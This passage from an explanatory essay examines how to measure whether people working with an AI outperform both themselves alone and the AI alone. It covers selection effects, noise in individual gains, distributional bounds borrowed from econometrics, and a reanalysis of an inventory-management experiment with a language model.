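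A still stricter standard is the "assembly bonus effect", which requires a group to outperform any single member and any combination of the members' separate efforts. The manager's assignment is one such combination, and the selection effect can equal the best assignment of whole workloads but can't exceed it. In *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?*, Tindale, Larson and colleagues (1992) debated whether an earlier experiment with experienced groups had demonstrated the assembly bonus effect.

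But nobody in the experiment had the manager's list. The participants sorted themselves, and to do this deliberately, each had to know whether the AI was better than they were. In the example, this knowledge raises the CE from zero, when people copy at random, to 6, when they sort correctly. Such knowledge is hard to acquire. Hemmer and colleagues cite evidence that people can struggle to assess their own abilities against an AI's, that some develop a bias against its advice, and that others follow it even when it is wrong.

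This reply is persuasive up to a point, but correct sorting doesn't prove good judgement. Experts may ignore an AI out of habit or pride, and novices may copy it because they don't know what else to do. If the experts happen to be better than the AI, the result looks the same as good judgement. Suppose the AI in the example improves from 70 to 85 and everyone keeps their old habits. Persons 1, 2 and 3 now score 85, person 4 still scores 80 and person 5 still scores 90. The average is 85, the same as the AI alone, so CE is zero. If person 4 had noticed the improvement and started copying the AI, the average would have been 86. An experimenter could test for judgement by changing the AI's accuracy and checking whether the right people change their behaviour.

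Researchers also define complementarity in ways that give different answers. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) count a combination as complementary whenever it outperforms both the person and the machine alone. This includes across-instance complementarity, where each case goes entirely to one or the other. In within-instance complementarity, both contribute to the decision on the same case, for example through a weighted average of their estimates.

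Hemmer and colleagues also include choosing between existing answers, but they measure it separately. They call a gain "inherent" if it comes from using the better of the two answers on a case, and "collaborative" if the final answer is better than both. Their example has 25 cases, and four errors are avoided. Three of those are an inherent gain. The other is the net collaborative gain, because the human and AI together solve three cases that neither could solve alone but get two wrong that the AI would have got right.

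Ferrario and colleagues set a stricter condition for complementarity, requiring the person and the AI to actively interact and exchange information. A stronger participant who ignores every recommendation does not meet this condition, however good the group's average is.

The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the practical question is what an assisted arrangement has to beat. If an organization can cheaply measure everyone's solo score and divide up the work as it likes, the benchmark in the example is 76, because the manager's assignment achieves that without any advice. Giving everyone the AI's help is then worthwhile only if it scores higher, which requires the average CE_i to be positive. If the organization can't measure solo scores or can't treat its staff differently, the benchmark is 70, and self-sorting adds 6 points.

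On either benchmark, the selection effect is a gain for the group but shows no synergy in any individual. None of the five people made better decisions than they could have made alone or by copying the AI, so the result is not evidence that a person and the AI together produced something neither had before.

### The same sorting within one person's work

So far, each person has either copied the AI on every case or ignored it on every case. A person can also copy it on only some cases, which can produce a positive CE_i.

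*Beyond AI advice* (2026) provides a simple model that divides a person's correct final answers into those where the person and the AI were both right, those where the person rightly rejected the AI's advice, and those where the person rightly took it. Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 49 cases, only the person is right on 21, only the AI is right on 21, and both are wrong on 9. If the person tosses a coin whenever they disagree, the expected score is still 70. If the person picks the right side in two-thirds of the disagreements, the score is 49 + 14 + 14 = 77, which beats both baselines by 7 points.

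In this example, the person's final answer is always one that they or the AI had already given. The gain comes from selection, as it did in the group of five, but here the selection is among cases rather than among people. Both baselines now apply to the same person, who scores 77 but would have scored 70 by always copying the AI or by always ignoring it.

The manager's objection is also weaker here. A manager can test people in advance to find out who is better than the AI, but can't know which side will be right about a new scan. A manager can at most assign cases by type, for example sending all the blurry scans to the radiologist, which helps only if each side is better on some type of case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a proof by Donahue and colleagues (2022), who summarize performance by an error rate for each type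 of case. If one side is at least as good as the other on every type, no combination in their framework can beat both. For the same reason, the baseline gap is zero when the AI is at least as good as every person.

The gain from assigning whole cases to either the person or the model also depends on what each knows. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a person and a model that each saw some of ten relevant facts, then calculated the best way to combine their estimates. The best combination relied more on choosing one estimate for each case when the two saw mostly the same facts, and more on blending the estimates when they saw different facts.

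To do better than a fixed rule, a person has to recognize which answer to trust in a given case. Campagner and colleagues connect this to metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell when one's own judgement or someone else's is reliable. Someone who sorts themselves correctly within a group only has to judge once whether the AI is better than they are overall, while beating both baselines by choosing between answers requires judging correctly in most of the disagreements that matter.

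## The gain of a single person over both baselines

A person's CE_i is their assisted score minus the larger of their solo score and the AI score. A positive CE_i means the person beat both baselines by at least that amount.

### Three ways to summarize a group

Researchers can summarize the individual effects in a group by their average, by the share of people whose CE_i is positive, or by the share whose CE_i exceeds some margin that matters in practice. A hospital might decide, for instance, that a gain of less than 5 points would not repay the cost of the software. These summaries can point in different directions, as three invented groups of ten people show:

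| Group | Average CE_i | Share above 0 | Share at 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people gain 1 point, one loses 19 | −1.0 | 90% | 0% |
| Two people gain 20 points, eight lose 2 | 2.4 | 20% | 20% |
| Six people gain 6 points, four lose 10 | −0.4 | 60% | 60% |

In the first group, almost everyone beats both baselines, but the gains are too small to matter and one bad result outweighs them. In the second group, the average looks good because of two people, while the other eight score below the higher of their two baselines. An organization that can choose who gets the AI's help needs to know about those eight, and it can't learn about them from the average.

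In the stock-management experiment by Baek and colleagues, the average and individual gains disagree. The average CE_i was 0.048 for one product, −0.012 for the second and 0.022 for the third, and only the first is clearly different from zero (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.091). Yet even for the second product, some participants must have beaten both baselines, according to a lower bound explained in the next section.

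In *Beyond Accuracy*, by contrast, the share of participants who beat both baselines and the average CE_i were both higher when the AI's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants judged which colour of dot was most common in an animation, with help from one of several AIs. Four of these AIs were equally accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right from wrong answers. The fitted average CE_i was about 10 percentage points higher with an AI whose confidence was almost perfectly informative than with one whose confidence carried no information.

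### The missing half of the comparison

CE_i compares what a person does with the AI to what the same person would have done without it, but nobody can do the same case both ways from a fresh start. A radiologist who has seen the AI's reading of a scan can't then read the scan as if they hadn't, and one who reads the scan alone first has already formed an opinion before seeing the AI's reading. Baek and colleagues call this a missing-data problem.

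Researchers can still estimate the average CE_i without testing anyone both alone and with the AI, because an average of differences equals the difference of the averages. They can take the larger of each solo participant's score and the AI score, average the results, and subtract that average from the average score of a separate assisted group. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable.

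The data do not determine what share of people gain or lose. In the earlier example, two people score 60 and 80 alone, and two others score 75 and 85 with the AI. If the AI scores 70 alone, the better baselines are 70 and 80, so the average CE_i is 5. If the weaker person would score 75 with help, both people gain 5 points. If the weaker person would score 85, that person gains 15 points and the other loses 5. The data fit both cases, so the share of people who gain could be 100% or 50%.

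To choose between such explanations, experimenters have to observe the same people in both conditions, and every way of doing so introduces some other influence. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analyzes all 227 radiologists in the main part of the chest X-ray collection described earlier, which includes three designs of this kind.

In the largest study, each of the 159 radiologists read some X-rays with the AI's predictions and different ones without them, so one person's apparent gain may only mean that the assisted X-rays were easier.

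Another 33 radiologists read the same cases in separate sessions. Using the same cases keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison, but the design takes more time and participants can drop out. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used a similar design with a 28-day break and a random order of conditions. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 17 did not come back for the second session. The researchers detected no carryover between sessions, but a test on 51 people could miss a modest effect, and the people who stayed may differ from those who left.

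Randomizing the order of the sessions also corrects averages better than it corrects individual results. Suppose practice alone adds 3 points between the first session and the second, and the AI adds nothing. People who start without the AI appear to gain 3 points from it, and people who start with it appear to lose 3. These errors cancel in the group average, but each person's measured gain is still wrong by 3 points.

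Some experimenters fix the order instead. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, every participant read the same 90 chest X-rays under four conditions, at least a month apart, and always began without the AI. This order kept the AI's results from influencing the solo readings, but any benefit of practice would make the AI look more helpful than it was. The sessions were 114 days apart on average, so the four readings took most of a year.

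The remaining 35 radiologists in Martin's data worked in a human-first design: they reviewed 50 cases alone, then again with the AI's predictions. Part of any gain may come from reviewing the cases a second time. Steyvers and Kumar cite evidence that just delaying an AI's advice can improve decisions, perhaps because people use the delay to think.

Anchoring, the tendency to cling to a first answer, has the opposite effect and would make the measured CE_i too low for a workplace where the AI's answer appears immediately. Measuring the effect of the order of work requires another comparison. *Who Goes First?* (2022) assigned each of 19 radiologists to one of two workflows, balancing the groups for experience. Such a comparison can show how the order affects the average radiologist, but not how it affects each one, because each radiologist's results in the other order are missing.

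For separate cases that take a few minutes each, human-first designs probably give the most usable CE_i, provided a control group reviews the cases a second time without advice. Even then, the correction applies to the average, not to any particular person.

### When luck looks like a gain, and hides one

Even if an experimenter could wipe a participant's memory between conditions, the resulting CE_i would be only an estimate, because a score on a limited number of cases depends partly on luck. The cases may happen to suit the person, and people don't always give the same answer to the same case.

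A person's expected performance is the score they would average over a large number of similar cases if their ability stayed the same. Their true CE_i compares their expected performance with the AI against two baselines, their expected performance alone and the AI's expected performance. One test gives an observed CE_i, which can be higher or lower than the true value. A lucky run with the AI can make it look as if the person gained, while a lucky run alone raises the baseline and can hide a real gain.

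To see how large these errors can be, suppose everyone in a group has a true accuracy of 70%, both alone and with the AI, and the AI alone is also 70% accurate. Nobody truly gains or loses from using the AI. Each person answers 20 cases alone and a different 20 with the AI. The experimenter knows the AI's accuracy exactly, so the AI baseline is 14 right out of 20.

To appear to beat both baselines, a person needs at least 15 right answers with the AI, and more than they got alone. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in repeated independent trials, gives a 41.6% chance of getting 15 or more and a 58.4% chance of getting 14 or fewer. There are two ways to succeed:

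- The assisted score is at least 15 and the solo score is at most 14. The chance of this is 0.416 × 0.584, or 24.3%.
- Both scores are at least 15 and the assisted score is higher. Both reach 15 with a chance of 0.416 × 0.416, or 17.3%. They tie in 5.5% of all tests, and the assisted score is higher in half of the remaining 11.8%, which gives 5.9%.

Together these come to 30.2%. About three people in ten appear to have achieved synergy in a group where nobody has.

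The average CE_i is wrong in the opposite direction. The average assisted score is 14. The baseline is 14 for everyone who got 14 or fewer right alone, but it rises to 15, 16 or more for people who had a lucky solo run. To find the average rise, multiply each possible excess over 14 by its probability:

1 × 0.179 + 2 × 0.130 + 3 × 0.072 + 4 × 0.028 + 5 × 0.007 + 6 × 0.001 ≈ 0.8

The average baseline is therefore 14.8 right answers, and the average CE_i is 14 − 14.8 = −0.8 cases out of 20, or −4 percentage points.

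One research team could report from these data that 30% of people achieve synergy with the AI, and another that the average person ends up 4 points short of their better baseline. Both would have done their sums correctly. Recruiting more people would not help either team, since a sample of 10,000 would only bring the results closer to 30% and −4. More cases per person do help, though not with every summary:

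| Cases per condition | Appear to beat both baselines | Appear to gain 5 points or more | Apparent average CE_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 30% | −4.0 points |
| 100 | 34% | 11% | −1.8 points |
| 500 | 36% | under 1% | −0.8 points |

With more cases, the apparent average loss shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of people who seem to gain 5 points or more. But the share who appear to beat both baselines rises, because exact ties become rare and even a tiny lucky difference counts as a win. In the limit, each of a person's two scores is above the AI's half of the time, so at least one is above it three-quarters of the time. The assisted score is the higher of the two in half of those tests, so 37.5% of people appear to beat both baselines.

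The share of people with a positive gain is hard to interpret without an estimate of how large that share would be by chance alone. The share whose gain exceeds a set margin is a safer summary, if the test is long enough that chance differences are smaller than the margin.

The 30% applies when people answer separately in the two conditions. In a human-first design, someone who never changes an answer gets the same score twice, so luck can't make them appear to beat both baselines. Luck can affect the comparison only through the answers that people change.

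A test can also miss a real gain. If a person's true accuracy with the AI were 80%, and everything else stayed the same, they would still fail to beat both baselines in about 35% of tests with 20 cases per condition.

### Reducing the error

Beyond Accuracy gives an idea of how many cases are enough. Its participants each answered 100 cases, and their accuracy before advice averaged 55% with a standard deviation of 12 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, which accounts for 17% of the observed variance (the square of the standard deviation), so most of the spread reflected real differences between participants. With only 20 cases each, chance would have accounted for about half of the variance.

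Testing people twice is another safeguard. In the example, someone with no true gain has a 30% chance of appearing to beat both baselines in one test but only a 9% chance of doing so in two separate tests. For someone with a true gain of 10 points, the chances are 65% and 43%. Requiring two successes excludes most of the people who would succeed once by luck, but also more than half of those with a true gain of 10 points.

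A gentler method is to use half of the cases to find who seems to gain and the other half to measure how much. Gains that came from luck will not carry over to the second half. Both Martin and Yu et al. separate cases in a similar way when they test whether weaker radiologists gain more, where regression to the mean can otherwise produce a false answer.

Statistical models of ability go further by combining each person's score with what the rest of the group reveals. In the simplest version:

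estimated ability = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people. With the figures from Beyond Accuracy, it would be about 0.83 for 100 cases and 0.49 for 20. Someone who scored 75% in a group averaging 55% would have an estimated ability of 72% after 100 cases, but only 65% after 20.

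Yu and colleagues applied a method of this kind, empirical Bayes, to the effects of AI help on individual radiologists and still found substantial differences. AI help reduced the average error by 0.47 points on a 100-point scale in the half of the radiologists who benefited more, and increased it by 0.36 points in the other half. These are differences in augmentation, since the comparison leaves out the AI's own score.

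Estimating CE_i takes one more step because its baseline is the higher of the person's solo score and the AI's score. Suppose a person's true solo score is equally likely to be 65 or 75, and the AI scores 70. The baseline is then equally likely to be 70 or 75, so it averages 72.5. Using only the best single estimate of the solo score, 70, would put the baseline too low, at 70. A model should therefore calculate CE_i for every plausible level of ability and average the results. It can also give the probability that a person's true CE_i is positive, which is more informative than a yes or no.

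### What a positive score entitles us to believe

The probability that an apparent gain is real depends on how common real gains are. Suppose everyone in the 20-case example either gains nothing from the AI or truly gains 10 points. If half truly gain, a person who appears to beat both baselines has a 68% chance of having truly gained. If only one in ten truly gains, the chance is 19%. The newer synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives little support for assuming that half truly gain, since the average across the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone was a loss. But those results are for groups, and real individual gains may be more common than they suggest.

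Suppose longer tests establish that a dermatologist's CE_i with a certain AI has been positive for two years. Today the dermatologist and the AI diagnose a patient together. Does their record give the patient a reason to believe the diagnosis?

Ferrario and colleagues argue that past complementarity gives people a defeasible reason to accept the result, one that further information can weaken or cancel. They start from process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A later version, computational reliabilism, applies this to computer simulations and AI systems. Ferrario and colleagues extend it to a person and an AI who work together in a fixed way on a fixed kind of task. A patient, manager or regulator is justified in accepting the result if this joint process is reliable, and past complementarity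 is one piece of evidence that it is.

They offer this account in reply to four criticisms of complementarity. One is that the concept has no clear theoretical basis. Researchers can say that a person and an AI together outperformed both baselines, but not what follows from that. On the reliabilist account, this result supports the claim that the person or the AI alone would have been less reliable.

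Critics also point out that people can measure complementarity only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI on a particular scan. Ferrario and colleagues accept this and treat complementarity as a track record. Its value depends on how stable it has been, and an update to the AI or a change in the patients can suddenly reduce that value.

A third complaint is that the measure covers only relative accuracy, so even a poor doctor and a poor AI can pass. A good overall result can also hide high error rates for some groups of patients. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also ask for evidence on whether the task is well defined, whether the validation is adequate by the standards of the field, and whether the institution trains its staff, monitors errors and controls updates.

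Finally, complementarity as a yes-or-no verdict ignores the size of the gain and what it cost. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost:

net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost

Here λ (lambda) is the smallest improvement an institution will accept for each unit of cost. Suppose working with the AI prevents three errors per 100 scans and takes two extra hours. A hospital that demands at least one prevented error per hour has a net gain of 3 − (1 × 2) = 1, while a hospital that demands two has a net loss of 1, since 3 − (2 × 2) = −1. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner compares voices on robbery calls with suspects' voices. She and her software usually agree, so working through their disagreements improves accuracy only slightly, while every extra step has to be documented for court. The laboratory can be highly reliable without pursuing that gain.

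Complementarity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability on this account. It is not necessary because a person who always follows an AI that never makes a mistake is perfectly reliable, even though nobody can outperform that AI. To show that it is not sufficient, Ferrario and colleagues imagine a mathematics student, Jack, who does his homework with a free language model that occasionally invents steps. Jack and the model have a good record of catching each other's errors. His classmate Lloyd, who needs answers in a hurry, has some reason to accept theirs, but not a strong one, because nobody has validated the model for this work and no institution backs it.

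The account sensibly corrects the habit of treating complementarity as the final test of a system, but it also makes the comparison with the baselines less important than it first seems. A patient who knows that the dermatologist and the AI together are right 95% of the time already has a good reason to accept their diagnosis. Learning that the dermatologist alone is right 90% of the time, and the AI alone 92%, adds little to that reason. The comparison matters much more to the clinic, which has to decide whether to keep using the two together.

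It is also unclear whose record counts. Ferrario and colleagues define the process by its task, its AI and its way of working, and they allow different qualified people to take part. This raises what philosophers call the generality problem, which is that any single event belongs to many types of process, some more reliable than others. Today's diagnosis is a case of dermatologists using this AI, and also of this particular dermatologist using it. The clinic will have far more data on the first, but a positive CE for all its dermatologists together could be a selection effect, with no gain over both baselines for the one treating the patient. Her own record is more relevant, but much noisier when she has few cases. A model that combines the two, as in the formula for estimated ability, gives her record more weight as her cases accumulate.

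## The smallest share of people who must have gained

An experiment with separate groups can sometimes prove that some people beat both baselines, although it can't identify them. Suppose an AI scores 70 alone. In a large randomized experiment, 30% of the people who work alone score above 70, compared with 60% of the people who work with the AI's help. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so about 30% of the assisted people would have scored above 70 without help. Even if all of those people are among the 60%, another 30% of the assisted group scored above 70 with help and would not have done so alone. Their better baseline is the AI's 70, which they beat, so at least 30% of the group has a positive CE_i.

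The selection effect can't produce this result. If weaker people copied the AI and stronger people ignored it, the weaker ones would score exactly 70, and the share above 70 would stay at 30%.

Baek and colleagues prove a general version of this argument and apply it to their stock-management experiment. They conclude that at least 30% to 60% of participants beat both baselines, depending on the product. The proof is correct, but the percentages are much less certain than the published intervals suggest.

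### Comparing the groups at every threshold

Thresholds above the AI's score of 70 can reveal gains that a comparison at 70 misses. For example, someone who would score 75 alone and scores 85 with help is above 70 either way, but is above 80 only with help. The table extends the example to higher thresholds. As before, a person's better baseline is the larger of their solo score and the AI score.

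| Threshold | Better baseline at or below it | Assisted score at or below it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 75 | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| 80 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 85 | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| 90 | 100% | 95% | 5 points |

The argument works at each threshold, so we can use the one with the largest difference. Here that threshold is 80, so at least 40% of people must have gained.

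To write this as a formula, let a be a person's better baseline and b their assisted score, so that CE_i = b − a. Let F_a(t) be the share of people whose better baseline is at or below t, and F_b(t) the share whose assisted score is. These are the cumulative distributions of a and b. Theorem 1 of Baek and colleagues then states that, for any margin δ of zero or more:

share of people with CE_i > δ ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t + δ) over all thresholds t

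When δ is zero, the right-hand side is the largest vertical gap between the two curves where the baseline curve is higher. Statisticians call this the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. When δ is positive, the right-hand side is the smallest share of people who must have gained more than δ. With δ = 5 in the example, the largest difference is F_a(75) − F_b(80) = 80% − 50%, so at least 30% of people gained more than 5 points.

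Researchers can estimate both curves without testing anyone twice. The assisted group's scores give F_b directly. For F_a, they take the solo group's scores and replace each one below the AI's with the AI's score.

### Why the bound holds, and what "tight" means

If a person's better baseline is at or below t and their assisted score is above t + δ, they must have gained more than δ. So the share of people who gained more than δ is at least the share who meet both conditions.

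Nobody observes both conditions in the same person, but the Fréchet inequality gives a minimum for the overlap. If 70% of people meet one condition and 60% meet another, at least 70% + 60% − 100% = 30% must meet both, because there aren't enough people to keep the two groups apart. In general, the overlap is at least the sum of the two shares minus one:

F_a(t) + (1 − F_b(t + δ)) − 1 = F_a(t) − F_b(t + δ)

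This holds for every t, so it holds for the t that gives the largest value.

Baek and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning nobody can derive a higher one from the two distributions alone. For any two distributions, there is a way to match baselines with assisted scores so that exactly this share of people gains.

The five people in the earlier example have better baselines of 70, 70, 70, 80 and 90. Suppose a comparable group of five scores 72, 75, 78, 85 and 88 with the AI's help. All the assisted scores are above 70 but only two of the baselines are, so the bound is 60%, or three people. Only three people gain if the three lowest baselines are matched with the three highest assisted scores and the remaining scores are matched in order. The table compares this matching with one in which as many people as possible gain.

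| Better baseline | Assisted score, fewest gainers | Assisted score, most gainers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 78 | 72 |
| 70 | 85 | 75 |
| 70 | 88 | 78 |
| 80 | 72 | 85 |
| 90 | 75 | 88 |
| Number who gain | 3 | 4 |

The average CE_i is 3.6 points in both columns, and an experiment with separate groups can't tell them apart.

Even a tight bound may be far from the true share. For only three people to gain, the person who scores 80 without help must drop to 78 or lower with it. If everyone keeps their rank, as in the right-hand column, that person rises to 85 and four people gain.

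### An older result from econometrics

The same mathematics appeared decades earlier. A. N. Kolmogorov asked how much one can know about the sum of two random quantities from their separate distributions. G. D. Makarov published the first solution in 1981, and Williamson and Downs gave the version for differences in 1990. The result is useful to economists, who want to know how many people a job-training programme or a welfare reform helped but never see the same person both with and without it. Fan and Park (2010) applied these "Makarov bounds" to randomized experiments in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*.

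Theorem 1 is one of these bounds in different notation. Fan and Park give the largest possible share of people whose gain is at most δ. Subtracting that share from one gives the smallest possible share whose gain is more than δ, which is the formula above. Baek and colleagues prove the theorem from scratch and do not cite this literature. Their contribution is to apply it to the better baseline. An economist would normally compare assisted scores with solo scores, which gives a bound on augmentation. Replacing solo scores that are below the AI's score with the AI's score gives a bound on synergy instead.

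The older results also include an upper bound, which Baek and colleagues do not report. A person whose assisted score is at or below t and whose better baseline is at or above t can't have gained. By the same Fréchet argument:

share of people with CE_i > 0 ≤ 1 − the largest value of (share with b ≤ t) − (share with a < t)

In the five-person example, no one's assisted score is above 88, and 80% of the baselines are below 88. The other 20% of people therefore did not gain, so at most 80% did, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

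When t is the AI's score, the upper bound is the share of people who beat the AI when assisted. Everyone's better baseline is at least the AI's score, so only these people can have gained. In the opening example, the upper bound is 60% and the lower bound is 40%, so the true share who gained is between 40% and 60%.

The distinction between "below" and "at or below" matters when there are ties. Fan and Park assume continuous outcomes, where exact ties have zero probability, and their formula uses "at or below" for both groups. But many people's better baselines exactly equal the AI's score. Without adjustment, their formula gives an upper bound of 100% in the example instead of 60%. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) shows when this distinction changes the bounds and when some matching attains them.

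Each bound is also the best possible only for its own margin. A researcher could calculate the smallest possible shares of people who gained anything, more than 5 points, and more than 10 points. Each figure would be correct, but there may be no single matching that produces all three.

### Narrowing the range

Fan and Park show that information collected about people before the experiment can narrow the range. Researchers calculate the bounds separately for each type of person and then average them.

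Suppose half the participants are novices who would score 70 working alone, the same as the AI, and half are experts who would score 80. With the AI's help, the novices score 80, while the experts start copying the AI and fall to 70. In both conditions, half the scores are 70 and half are 80, so the two curves are identical and the lower bound is zero. But if the experimenters gave everyone a test beforehand, they could separate the novices from the experts and would find that all the novices gained and none of the experts did. The average of the two groups' lower bounds is then 50%, which is the true share of people who gained.

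*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) summarizes other ways economists have found to narrow the range. One is to assume that people who would do well without the treatment also tend to do well with it. This seems reasonable for most kinds of AI assistance, but it rules out cases like the experts who start copying.

Comparing random pairs of assisted and unassisted people can't replace the bounds. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (Ruiz and Madrid Padilla, 2022) explains that how often the assisted person does better in such pairs is a different quantity from the share of people who benefit. In the example with novices and experts, half the people gained, but a random assisted person beats the better baseline of a random unassisted person only 25% of the time.

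### The inventory experiment

Baek and colleagues ran their experiment in a classroom, with 69 volunteers whose grades did not depend on it. They played a web-based game with real sales records from the clothing retailer H&M, managing one product at a time for a shop. Each week they decided how many items to order. The shop earned a fixed margin on each item sold, paid a storage cost for each item left over, and lost any sale it did not have in stock. The score was profit as a share of the ideal profit, with losses counted as zero.

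The three products differed in how orders arrived. Swimwear orders arrived at once, and blazer orders took one week. Trouser orders also took a week, but each had a 25% chance of never arriving, and nobody told the participants when an order was lost.

Each participant played one round with each product and each way of working, paired at random. That would have given 207 rounds, but some participants ran out of time or stopped for other reasons, which left 187. That is about 21 rounds for each combination of product and way of working.

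| Way of working | Who sets the order | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | the formula | 0.376 |
| Language model alone | the model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 |
| Person with the formula | the person | 0.466 |
| Person with the formula and the model | the person | 0.534 |
| Model with written guidance | the model, with optional advice from the person every four weeks | 0.464 |

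The formula is a standard method from operations research, the mathematical study of business decisions. It calculates the average and spread of past demand, sets a target for stock on hand and on the way, and orders enough to reach it, up to a cap. It assumes that demand is stable and that every order arrives on time.

The language model received the formula's recommendation, the product description, the date, and the history of sales and deliveries. It then recommended an order and explained its reasons. Baek and colleagues tested three models elsewhere in the paper and state that all results in its main part are for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They do not name a model separately when describing the classroom experiment.

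The "human alone" in this experiment is a person with the formula. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because many companies already work this way. A positive CE_i means a participant did better with the language model's advice than with only the formula's advice, and better than the model did by itself. People without any tool might well have done worse, although the formula did so poorly by itself that it could also have misled some participants.

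After adjusting for differences between participants and between products, Baek and colleagues estimate that the language model's advice raised a person's score by 0.0675 on average (p = 0.00025). People with this advice also did better on average than the model alone (p = 0.000009). The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

For the CE of about 0.05 reported earlier, the researchers took the better of the two average baselines for each product and then averaged over products (0.5338 − 0.4842 = 0.0496). The individual results are less uniform:

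| Product | Average CE_i (95% interval) | Smallest share who gained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% (36.0% to 80.5%) |
| Blazer | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% (12.0% to 58.0%) |
| Trousers | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% (15.6% to 66.0%) |

The average CE_i is clearly above zero only for swimwear. The mean across the three products is (0.048 − 0.012 + 0.022) ÷ 3, or about 0.019. The earlier estimate that the baseline gap accounts for about three-fifths of the CE is based on this mean.

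The blazer shows why Baek and colleagues wanted the bound as well as the average. Its average CE_i is slightly negative, yet the estimated bound is 30%. This can happen if some participants beat both baselines but the others' total shortfall was larger than those gains.

### How participants improved on the model

A participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored about as much as the model, so the participants' average advantage over the model must have come from orders they changed. Baek and colleagues compared the participants' orders with the model's recommendations week by week and found that the patterns differed by product.

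In the later weeks, participants ordered considerably more trousers than the model recommended. The formula counts a lost order as stock on its way. Suppose the target is 200 pairs, the shop has 50, and an order for 100 has disappeared. The formula still counts those 100 and recommends ordering only 50, when the shop needs 150. Many participants noticed that an order was missing. The model sometimes overruled the formula, but at other times it failed to detect the missing order and followed the formula's recommendation.

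In summer, participants ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. They also often departed from its recommendations just after demand jumped.

In the rounds where participants could only advise the model, their messages fit these patterns. Some participants told the model to ignore stock in transit because orders were not arriving. Others pointed out that blazers sell poorly in summer, or that demand for swimwear was falling and the shop should order cautiously.

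Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model reason about the same things but make partly different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. The evidence is consistent with this conclusion but does not establish it. The weekly comparison averages over participants, so it does not show that the people who spotted lost orders were the ones who beat both baselines. The advice in the messages was often sensible, yet the rounds with written guidance scored no better than the model alone. Noticing a problem seems to have helped mainly when the participant could change the order immediately.

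### How much of the bound could be chance

With 21 people in each group, a bound of 30% is weaker evidence than it looks. The theorem applies to the true distributions, but the researchers had only samples. They also searched for the threshold with the largest difference, which tends to pick up chance differences.

Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, give an exact formula for how large such differences get. It applies to two groups of equal size, n, from the same continuous distribution, so that the true gap is zero. The chance that the largest one-sided gap in the samples is at least k/n is:

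C(2n, n + k) ÷ C(2n, n)

Here C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from m. For n = 21, the average gap is about 17 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. The usual large-sample approximation gives 19. A gap as large as the 30.2% for the blazer would occur in roughly 10% to 15% of such experiments, and one as large as the 35.9% for the trousers in 5% to 7%. One as large as the 60.5% for swimwear would occur in fewer than one in 1,000.

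Ties make the problem smaller. Everyone who would do worse than the AI has the AI's score as their better baseline, so those baselines don't differ by chance. For the blazer, 70% of the participants without the model's advice scored at or below the model. If the assisted scores were tied to the same extent, the average chance gap would fall from 19 points to about 13, by the large-sample approximation, and the chance of reaching 30.2% would fall from about 15% to about 5%. This would make the blazer result more convincing, but only if everyone who copied the model got exactly its average score.

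All three published intervals are above zero, but this is weak evidence that anyone gained. Baek and colleagues calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, drawing new samples from their own participants 10,000 times and recalculating the bound each time. The estimated bound can never be negative, and with samples this small it is nearly always positive, even when the true gap is zero. The new samples also carry over any chance gap in the original data and add more chance differences to it.

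Fan and Park warned that the standard bootstrap can fail for these bounds and recommended drawing smaller samples instead. Their large-sample theory also assumes one threshold is clearly the best. That assumption fails when the two distributions are the same, because every threshold then gives a difference of zero. They tested their methods with 1,000 to 4,000 people per group. In a 2009 chapter, *Partial identification of the distribution of treatment effects and its confidence sets*, they proposed estimators that correct for the bias.

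Ruiz and Madrid Padilla offer a more cautious method. Their margin of error is valid for any distribution, any sample size and any choice of δ:

margin = √(ln(4/α) ÷ 2) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 21 people in each group, the margin is about 65 percentage points, larger than any of the three estimates. The method is deliberately conservative, so a margin this wide does not make the data uninformative. But an experiment would need almost 900 people per group to reduce the margin to 10 points.

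### When the AI itself is lucky

Another problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that Baek and colleagues treat the AI's score as a fixed number, its average over 100 runs on each product. The model's recommendations vary from run to run, so a participant who copies all of them may score above or below that average.

If every participant would do worse than the AI when working alone, and all of them copy it, each assisted score is in effect a separate run of the model. About half of these runs score above the AI's average, which is the better baseline for every participant. The bound therefore comes out at about 50%, although no participant has contributed anything.

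This could fully explain the blazer result. If 70% of participants copied the model and 30% ignored it, about half of those who copied it would beat the model's average by luck. The bound would then be around 35%, higher than the 30.2% that Baek and colleagues report.

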